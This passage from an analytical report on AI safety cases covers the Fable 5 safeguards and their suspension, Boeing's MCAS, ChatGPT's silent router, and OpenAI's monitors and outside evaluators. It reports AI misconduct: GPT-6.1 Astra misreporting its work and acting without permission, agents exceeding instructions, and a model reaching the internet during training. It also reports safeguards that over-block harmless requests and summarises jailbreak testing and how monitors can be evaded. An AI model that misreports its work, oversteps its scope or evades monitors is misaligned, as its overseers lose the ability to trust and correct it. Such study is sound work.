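On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners who defend important software. Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to their *System Card* (2026).

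For cybersecurity, Fable 5 uses a probe followed by a classifier, much like the cascade described earlier. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, usually answers instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does.

Without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote a complete working exploit in 88.4% of trials in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The safety case for Fable 5 therefore depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

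Anthropic compares the risk from each release with the risk from the previous one. This is an easier baseline than the uplift model's, which subtracts the risk in a world without the assistant. Anthropic's comparison shows only that the latest increase in risk was small. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 10%, it would end up about 2.6 times as high as at the start.

Anthropic's claims about biology are more cautious. It treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and considers the remaining catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible". It judges that the model cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to design new ones, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also thinks that a determined state could have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for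 example by stealing the weights, which no classifier would prevent.

One of the biology tests measured something close to what the uplift model needs. Six biologists, each working with a language model expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease using Mythos 5. Independent experts estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams with a general biologist also did better than all three teams with a specialist. The experts' estimates suggest a large time saving, but the teams produced plans on paper, and no team worked without AI for comparison.

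### What the testers found

Anthropic expects the cybersecurity safeguards to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Several groups tested them:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one |
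| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | An exploit for a Firefox flaw, and some simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

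Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the time of release. The results support the claim that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than earlier models. The strongest support comes from the last row, where the same attacker faced different safeguards.

The bug bounties deserve less weight than their size suggests. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Real attackers can do both, so these red teamers had fewer advantages than the attackers they represented, which is the reverse of what Clymer and colleagues require. Anthropic acknowledges these limits and that the probe on Opus 4.8 was not identical to the one on Fable 5.

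The Security Institute's result is the most worrying. Another partner had tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked, but the institute's experts devised a new one within hours. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model, and they warned that the time and effort they had spent did not measure how robust it was compared with other models.

Most of these results describe the effort needed for a first success, not for each further one, which the uplift example suggests matters more. Requiring a few days of expert work would protect very little if the resulting method then worked on everything and stayed in use. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. But the system card gives no threshold like T and no estimate of how many people would try, so its verdict of "low" risk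 is a judgement rather than a calculation.

### Why Fable 5 was suspended

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

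The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. With those prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argues that this did little harm. In its tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" was meant to ensure that a minor jailbreak would unlock only harmless material, and according to Anthropic, the Amazon method unlocked nothing beyond it.

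If Anthropic's tests are right, the method added almost no risk under the uplift model, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. But outsiders cannot weigh that against the government's view. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. When the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote only that it had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had not specified in the system card what kind of bypass would make the safeguards inadequate, so the two sides had no agreed standard for judging this one.

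Anthropic restored access on 1 July. To fix the problem, it added a single filter aimed at the reported technique, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The 99% figure doesn't cover new variations of the technique. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

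Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring jailbreaks on four criteria. Two measure what an attacker gains, which is how far the jailbreak goes beyond existing tools and how many kinds of attack it works for. The other two measure how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily people can find it. These criteria correspond roughly to the success curves and the evasion time in the uplift model. None covers how many people would try an attack, so developers could use the scores to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but not to determine how much risk remains.

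## What operators and users are told

A patch or monitor can pass its tests and still fail in use because operators and users do not know about it. An operator might fine-tune the model and weaken a patch, or switch off a monitor because its false alarms annoy customers. A driver might wait for the car to brake for a pedestrian whose detection the monitor has just rejected. A safety case that assumes people will avoid such mistakes has to show that someone told them what they needed to know.

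Developers can disclose four separate things, which operators and users need for different reasons.

| Disclosure | Why an operator needs it | Why a user needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The flaw | To judge whether its own customers are likely to run into it | To know what to double-check |
| The existence of the patch or monitor | To avoid removing it by accident | To recognise an intervention |
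| Its measured limits | To stay within the tested conditions and prepare for misses | To decide how far to rely on it |
| Each intervention as it happens | To count false alarms and notice misuse | To judge the answer, or take over |

The measured limits matter most to an operator and are the easiest to leave out. If a model's activation cap had a threshold that was probably wrong for Swahili, an operator with Swahili-speaking customers could not tell this from an average score or from a statement that the model has a cap. A company that ran cars with SMIRK's ghost detector near roadworks would need the figure for road workers.

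Users can rarely do much with a coverage figure. They mainly need to know when the safeguard has just acted, so that they can rephrase a question, restart a task or brake the car. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks meets this need well by pausing the session and alerting the user.

People who see too many notices stop reading them, and most alarms from a typical monitor are false. A notice prevents harm only if the person can act on it in time. SMIRK's driver has less than four seconds to react, so a warning light might make the safety case look more complete without preventing many collisions.

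### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of a company leaving a safeguard out of the manual is Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX. MCAS was conventional software, not a learned system, but like a patch, it compensated for a known flaw in an aircraft that Boeing had chosen not to redesign.

To compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided in 2011 to put larger engines on its existing 737. The 737 sits close to the ground, so engineers had to mount these engines higher and further forward. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that this changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust could pitch the nose up further and risk a stall, in which the wings lose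 lift. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken, but the rules require a smooth transition.

Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The FAA Technical Advisory Board's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of an existing system that improves handling at certain speeds and angles of attack.

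MCAS created a new hazard because it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". According to the committee, Boeing never told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airlines or their pilots about this test.

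### What Boeing left out

The committee found that in 2013 Boeing tried to avoid having MCAS classed as a new function, because that would have meant higher costs, closer scrutiny during certification and more pilot training. On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds. A few hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the crew manual. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and that it worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The committee found no evidence showing whether he knew about the redesign.

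Southwest Airlines saw a description of MCAS in a Boeing presentation in 2014, but the information did not reach its pilots. Telling an operator about a system therefore does not guarantee that the people who use it will learn about it.

Boeing also rejected an indicator light for MCAS because an existing light covered faults in the larger system that included MCAS. The proposed light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, so it was not designed for the fault behind the crashes, but pilots would still have learned from it that MCAS existed. Notes from a 2014 Boeing meeting list an MCAS failure as "minor" if the aircraft alerted pilots to it and "major" if it did not.

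Another warning, meant to appear when the two sensors disagreed, failed to work on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing had accidentally accepted software that tied the warning to an optional display. Boeing reported the problem to its supplier in August 2017 but did not acknowledge it publicly until after the first crash.

### The crashes and the return to service

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

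The next crew took off without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people.

The two Lion Air flights suggest that information could have saved the second crew, since the aircraft and the fault were the same. The comparison is imperfect, because the first crew also had a third person free to look for the cause. It also partly supports Boeing's view that pilots could handle the fault with known procedures, because the stabilizer trim cutout switches worked whether or not the pilots knew about MCAS.

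Better information did not prevent the second crash. In November 2018, the FAA had ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. According to the FAA (2020), flight data from both accidents showed that the crews could not manage the stabiliser along with all the other effects of the sensor failure.

The FAA therefore required changes to the design as well as the manual before it let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. Boeing had to make MCAS use both sensors, activate only once each time the angle became too high, and leave the pilots enough control to counter it. After these changes, safe flight was no longer supposed to depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. A developer whose fallback relies on a driver or user should have to meet the same standard wherever it can.

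The FAA also required much fuller disclosure. Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures and made the sensor warning work on every aircraft. AIN (2020) reported that a draft of the training rules required each pilot to experience MCAS activating in a full-flight simulator. The final order required MCAS training that included simulator sessions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*.

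Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its tone towards Boeing is harsh, but its account of the sensor fault and the crashes agrees with the FAA's. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the original certification complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations did not require Boeing to tell pilots about a system that could put their aircraft into a dive.

### ChatGPT's safety router

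In spring 2025, an update made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, so flattering that it affirmed users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. OpenAI withdrew the update, but some users had become strongly attached to the model, according to The Decoder.

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced a monitor that uses another model as its fallback. ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said that reasoning models spend longer considering the context and, in its tests, followed safety guidelines more consistently.

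OpenAI had now disclosed that the monitor existed, but not its coverage or false alarm rate. It promised to notify parents with linked accounts if the system detected acute distress in their teenager, but did not promise to tell users about each switch.

The router went into testing later that month, and ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models. The Decoder reports that one user who tested the router found that it redirected harmless emotional or personal messages, as well as questions about the model's own persona. These tests show that false alarms happened, but not how often. Paying customers were especially angry because they had chosen a particular model and could not turn the router off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one of them, who complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model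 "basically UI theater".

Willison (2025) reproduces the reply from Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT. Turley said the router worked on one message at a time, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He described the router's targets as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder took to be broader than the acute distress mentioned in the announcement.

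Naming the model on request mainly helps people who already suspect a switch. A person in distress is unlikely to ask which model is answering. Someone who compares two models, or relies on one for work, may attribute an answer to the wrong model. OpenAI also misses reports of false alarms, because users cannot report the ones they never noticed.

There is still a reasonable case for a quiet switch. Suppose one message in 1,000 shows acute distress, and the router catches 90% of those but also redirects 2% of all other messages. Out of a million messages, it would redirect 900 correctly and 19,980 by mistake. A notice that the user seemed distressed would be wrong about 96% of the time, and might upset some of the people for whom it was right. A neutral label naming the model that wrote each answer would avoid this problem.

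OpenAI later acknowledged a wider backlash during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, saying it had "a lot of feedback to work on" but naming no specific change to the router. The Decoder points out that people on OpenAI's Reddit forum are unusually engaged, and that most ChatGPT users never look at the choice of models. Fewer people may therefore have minded than the complaints suggest. But users who ignore the choice of models are also the least likely to notice a silent switch.

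Anthropic faces the same choice about what to show users when Fable 5 hands a flagged request to a weaker model.

### What Article 13 requires

The European Union's AI Act will legally require some of these disclosures. Article 13 applies to high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, so a general chat assistant usually isn't covered. The provider, normally the developer, must give instructions for use to the deployer, the Act's term for an operator. The table compares the European Commission's *Article 13*, a version of the text with amendments up to July 2026, with the four kinds of disclosure.

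| Disclosure | What the provider must include | What Article 13 leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The flaw | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, including foreseeable misuse | How precisely to describe a failure |
| The existence of the patch or monitor | Measures for human oversight, and the maintenance and updates that the system needs | Whether to name a patch or an automatic monitor |
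| Its measured limits | The tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and anything known that may change them | Whether to give separate figures for the monitor |
| Each intervention | Where relevant, how the deployer can collect and interpret the system's logs | Whether to tell the user |

The duty to describe risky circumstances is broad. If a similar rule had applied to MCAS, Boeing would have found it hard to leave out the simulator test in which a pilot's slow reaction proved catastrophic.

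The rules on measured limits are weaker. A provider could report the accuracy of the whole system without giving the monitor's coverage or false alarm rate. For SMIRK, the combined figures look good but don't show the rejected road workers. Performance figures for specific groups of people would reveal such a problem, but Article 13 requires them only "when appropriate". The provider will presumably be the first to judge what is appropriate, and it may not want to draw attention to a weak result.

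Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* reproduces the Act's explanation of Article 13, which is that deployers should be able to understand how a system works, evaluate it and grasp its strengths and limitations. A deployer could not do this if it did not know that the system had a monitor. This supports reading Article 13 as requiring disclosure of the monitor, even though the article does not mention monitors.

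Providers do not have to comply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the duty begins on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, such as medical devices, which already fall under EU safety law. Both dates are later than those in the original Act. Until then, operators depend on contracts, other laws and what developers choose to publish.

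### What developers publish about their safeguards

Developers of large language models mostly disclose their safeguards in system cards (the reports that accompany a new model) and in separate posts and papers. These documents vary widely in what they cover.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 covers testing well, including the weaknesses of the tests, but sets no threshold for acceptable risk. OpenAI's account of its long-horizon model is more informative about the flaw and what users see when the monitor intervenes, but does not report how many unwanted actions the safeguards missed.

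Google's paper on probes for Gemini gives the most useful breakdown of measured limits. A computer security company building on Gemini would care most about false alarms on harmless security questions. The chosen probe flagged those questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, so the company would learn very little from an overall false alarm rate. However, these figures come from research probes, and the ones Google put into Gemini may behave differently.

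OpenAI keeps its full assessment separate from what it publishes. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write a Safeguards Report on how they designed the protections and checked that they work. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the report and advises management on whether to release the model. OpenAI publishes its findings when it releases a frontier model.

A later document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, publicly summarizes a fuller framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In it, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Operators would benefit from knowing those conditions. OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards and other reports, but does not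 say whether those details include the conditions.

### When disclosure helps attackers

The main argument for withholding detail is that attackers can use it, but how much they gain depends on what is disclosed. The exact wording of a jailbreak is itself an attack, so a developer has good reason to withhold it at least until a fix is in place. An attacker learns little from being told that a monitor exists, because a few refusals would reveal as much.

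Whether to disclose measured limits is harder to decide. An overall miss rate gives an attacker almost no guidance, but separate rates for each type of attack show which ones work best. An attacker could learn from Google's figures, for example, to have an AI model rewrite each request. Operators can also see from this breakdown that they shouldn't rely on the probe alone.

Notices of each intervention can also help attackers, who can keep changing a request until the notices stop. A silent switch to a weaker model makes this harder, because the attacker still gets an answer and may not realise that the attack failed. ChatGPT's router lost most of this advantage because ChatGPT named the active model when asked. Ordinary users seldom think to ask, but an attacker can do so after every message.

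These reasons for secrecy would not have justified Boeing's silence about MCAS, because nobody was trying to deceive the system. When failures are accidental, as in driver assistance, secrecy protects the developer more than the public.

Even for language models, secrecy offers limited protection. Attackers can learn a lot by experimenting, and someone may publish what they find. Shah and colleagues recommend testing safeguards against a red team that knows how they work. If a safeguard passes, its developer has less reason to hide the design. If it fails, the protection depends partly on secrecy, and the developer should say so in the safety case. Anthropic published the design of its classifiers and later used a similar design to protect Fable 5. It evidently thought the benefits of publishing outweighed the help to attackers.

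A common compromise is to give reviewers everything and publish a summary. The reviewers can then check whether the summary is fair, and the public does not need to see working attacks. But this arrangement depends on what the reviewers receive. With MCAS, the FAA did not receive the result of the simulator test. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites an international review team's finding that Boeing had not updated some certification documents after expanding the system. Boeing's chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

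Operators need more detail than the public summary gives, such as results for each language or type of request, but they do not need working jailbreaks. Developers could share that detail under a confidentiality agreement. For a widely available model, the agreement would stop few determined attackers from getting it, since almost anyone can become an operator by opening a developer account. It would offer more protection for a model such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to vetted partners.

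## Review of the case and upkeep after release

The people who write a safety case usually want the release to go ahead, so someone else has to look for reasons the argument might fail, and look again when the model, the monitor or the users change.

### What a reviewer should check

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish defeaters that show a claim to be false from defeaters that only give a reason to doubt it. SMIRK's rejection of road workers shows that the claim "the detector creates no new hazard" is false. If a red team tried only role plays, a reviewer has reason to doubt that the assistant resists jailbreaks in general, although it may resist other kinds. To find defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. The reviewer then starts from the harm that could still happen rather than from the evidence the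 developer chose to present.

A fix can look successful only because the developer described the flaw narrowly. Anthropic's added filter for Fable 5, for example, targets only the technique that Amazon reported. SMIRK's definition of a ghost leaves out radar noise, although a car that brakes hard for radar noise can be hit from behind just as easily. A reviewer can collect every recorded failure that led to the harm, or nearly did, and count how many fit the developer's description. If a fifth don't fit, even a perfect fix for the described flaw would not address them.

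The reviewer should also check that the tests are independent of the training data. Different examples are not enough if the same model wrote both sets or the same classifier labelled them. The reviewer should also check how often the developer looked at the results. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a monitor, each of which really catches 90% of failures, and tests them all on the same 100 failures. There is about a 70% chance that at least one version will catch 95 or more by luck. If the developer keeps that version and reports its score, the monitor will seem to miss at most half as many failures as it really does. Testing the chosen version on new failures would correct this.

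Reviewers should ask for test results without the patch or monitor and a record of when it was running. If a monitor catches 99% of failures but is off 1% of the time, the share of failures that get through roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. The harm is greater if attackers can tell when the monitor is off, or if the developer switches it off for the riskiest work, as OpenAI did in its July cyber evaluations. Stopping the system whenever the monitor fails keeps outages from letting failures through, but makes the system less available.

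### Who may say no

A reviewer's objections matter only if someone can stop the release because of them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that the committee gained the power in 2024 to delay releases over safety concerns. The advisory group reads the evidence but cannot block a release by itself, while the committee that can block one presumably relies on others to tell it when something is wrong.

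Under Anthropic's current policy, senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors, must give approval before big advances in capability. Anthropic also promises regular reports on overall risk, but says only that it will work towards having outsiders review them. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

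The right to say no also does little good if nobody uses it. According to Axios, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents weeks before the July breach of Hugging Face, but the staff on call let the evaluation they were watching continue. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and argued that companies need to change their culture as well as their rules. A reviewer can't easily measure culture, but can ask when a safety objection last delayed something and what happened to the person who raised it.

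### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Most AI safety cases concern a finished model, but risks now emerge earlier, during development, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). OpenAI's agents caused trouble in an evaluation in July and a training run in September, while the models involved were still unreleased.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and it doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

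*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes several proposed safeguards that would protect the evidence for a patch or monitor. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide its intentions from a monitor that reads that reasoning. Developers should track how often the model recognises tests and set a level at which they stop. They should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can edit later. The monitor should miss very little, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before it causes harm.

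The guidelines do not cover internal or public use of a model, so a developer would need a separate argument for those. For training runs, they list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers, and call for written dissents that describe how the run might go wrong. thezvi welcomes this but would add the board and technical staff, so that approval doesn't rest with one level of management. He also thinks that a misaligned attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This is a good rule for any case that relies on a monitor. If the model started trying to escape ten times as often and the monitor stopped every attempt, a log of completed escapes would stay empty even though the safety case now depended far more on the monitor.

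By November, the proposal had become partly compulsory inside OpenAI. Raj reports that every research job in which an AI agent uses a model must have an approved safety case. This makes it harder for staff to start an unreviewed job, but it doesn't guarantee that the approved argument is sound.

On 18 November, OpenAI said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet know how well the model behaves. As the model gains more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. It also tests how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. A monitor's developers need these results because a model is much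 easier to catch if it writes down its plan to cheat.

Reviewing each stage separately makes sense, because a monitor that works in an isolated environment may fail once the model has real tools and accounts. But OpenAI says only that its advisory group and board committee "may" examine these decisions, so it is unclear how many reach them.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can withhold a model that fails such a review, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways, according to a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (quoted by thezvi). It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was less lazy than earlier models, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope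 and on reporting its work to users (ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

OpenAI had handled a similar problem differently in July, when its long-horizon model exceeded its instructions. It trained that model further, added a monitor and let staff use it again. Jain said the company sets an extremely high bar for models it ships to users, which may explain the difference. A monitor would also have been less effective for GPT-6.1 Astra. When the July monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue it, and a user can't decide well if the model gives a false account of what it did.

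Withholding the model also cost OpenAI little by industry standards. OpenAI already had a strong product to sell in GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for less than a month, and it could reuse the base model for later versions. A developer without a good product on sale would have more reason to patch the model and release it anyway.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the model protected the public from its release, but not necessarily from OpenAI's own use of it. ITPro notes that the recent incidents mostly came from internal evaluations, and that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. OpenAI also gave no figure for the standard the model failed to meet, so outsiders don't know how bad a model has to be before the company withholds it.

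### Outside evaluators

Developers can also bring in outside reviewers. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give embedded evaluators the same level of access as employees, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) and *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) describe the terms.

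| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that monitors missed | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
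| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI says the assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics say this falls far short of what Altman promised. thezvi says the assessors have no access to Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion happens, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access shortly before he left,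 even though Altman had already promised much more.

Some critics have interests of their own. The parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, and the fired researchers may resent their former employer. But OpenAI and the assessors describe the most important restrictions in their own announcements, so the evidence for them does not depend on the critics. In October, METR said that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's current assignment is narrower than the assessment METR proposed.

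The terms leave Apollo some independence over what it publishes. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and a reader should then treat the gap as a reason to doubt the claim it concerns.

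Time may limit the assessments as much as access does. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than human researchers'. Apollo's team of six will have four months, so they should be able to read far more themselves.

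These assessments can test some of the claims in a monitor-based safety case. For example, Apollo will examine whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. The assessments are much less suited to showing that the monitor stays on and that staff respond to its alarms. To check that, an assessor would need operating records from a long period and interviews with people OpenAI had not selected. METR may later assess the monitors more broadly, but it and OpenAI had not agreed on the scope.

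### Events that should reopen a case

Even a good review applies only to the system the reviewer examined. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for changes separates the claim that a change is adequate from the claim that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly. For example, a retrained monitor might perform well in testing while half the servers still run the old one.

| Event | Claim it undermines | What to retest |
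| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | The patch or monitor meets its requirement | The patch on its original tests, and the monitor's coverage on the new model's failures |
| Retrained monitor | It meets its requirement and creates no new hazard | Coverage of each type of failure and false alarms for each group of users, including cases that the old monitor handled correctly |
| Changed threshold | It meets its requirement, and the fallback is safe | Coverage, false alarms, and whether staff can handle the new number of alarms |
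| New tools or users | The test data represent the operating conditions | The model and monitor in the new conditions, and the fallback with the new tools |
| Rise in alarms | The test data still represent real use | A sample of alarms and a sample of cases that the monitor passed |
| Incident | The failure mode has a clear description, and the fallback works | The recorded incident and variants of it, together with the response by staff |

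A new model version needs the broadest retest, because a monitor's coverage can fall even when the model improves. A changed threshold may need the least retesting if the developer has stored the monitor's scores and the model and its use have stayed the same. Engineers can then calculate the new coverage and false alarm rate from those scores without new tests.

A rise in alarms is harder to interpret. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alarms per million exchanges, of which 90 are genuine, and misses another 10 failures. The number of alarms then rises to 1,300 per million. If the extra 300 are all false, perhaps because more chemistry students are using the assistant, the monitor still misses only 10 failures. But if all 300 are genuine and the monitor still catches 90% of failures, the model now fails about 433 times per million exchanges and the monitor misses about 43 of them. Reviewers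 could distinguish the two situations by reading a sample of alarms, because about 7% would be genuine in the first and 30% in the second.

Developers should also investigate a fall in alarms. The model may have improved, or training may have shifted its failures towards kinds that the monitor cannot detect.

A discovery about the model can be a reason to reopen a safety case, even if nobody has changed anything. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. It then extended its monitoring rule from training and evaluations to all uses of Astra that involve tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, the company had also paused research jobs in which its leading models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It assessed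 each job before letting it resume, and many were still waiting in mid-August. This delayed research, but it meant that the people who wanted to restart the work had to justify doing so.

An incident can also undermine a claim other than the one people first suspect. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes a September incident in which an OpenAI model reached the internet during training. The monitor quickly raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as staff expected, and someone had to shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said this caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Retesting only the monitor would have missed the problem, which was in the fallback.

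Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November, addresses that problem, but its 35-second limit starts only when a person or monitoring system gives the instruction to stop, so staff still need a rule for when to give it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often false alerts have stopped jobs.

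Developers can also reopen a case to relax it. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would first check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A competitor's release might reduce the extra harm that OpenAI's model could do, since attackers would have another source of help. But it would not make OpenAI's monitor better at catching failures, so that part of the safety case should stay the same.

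### Approving changes in advance

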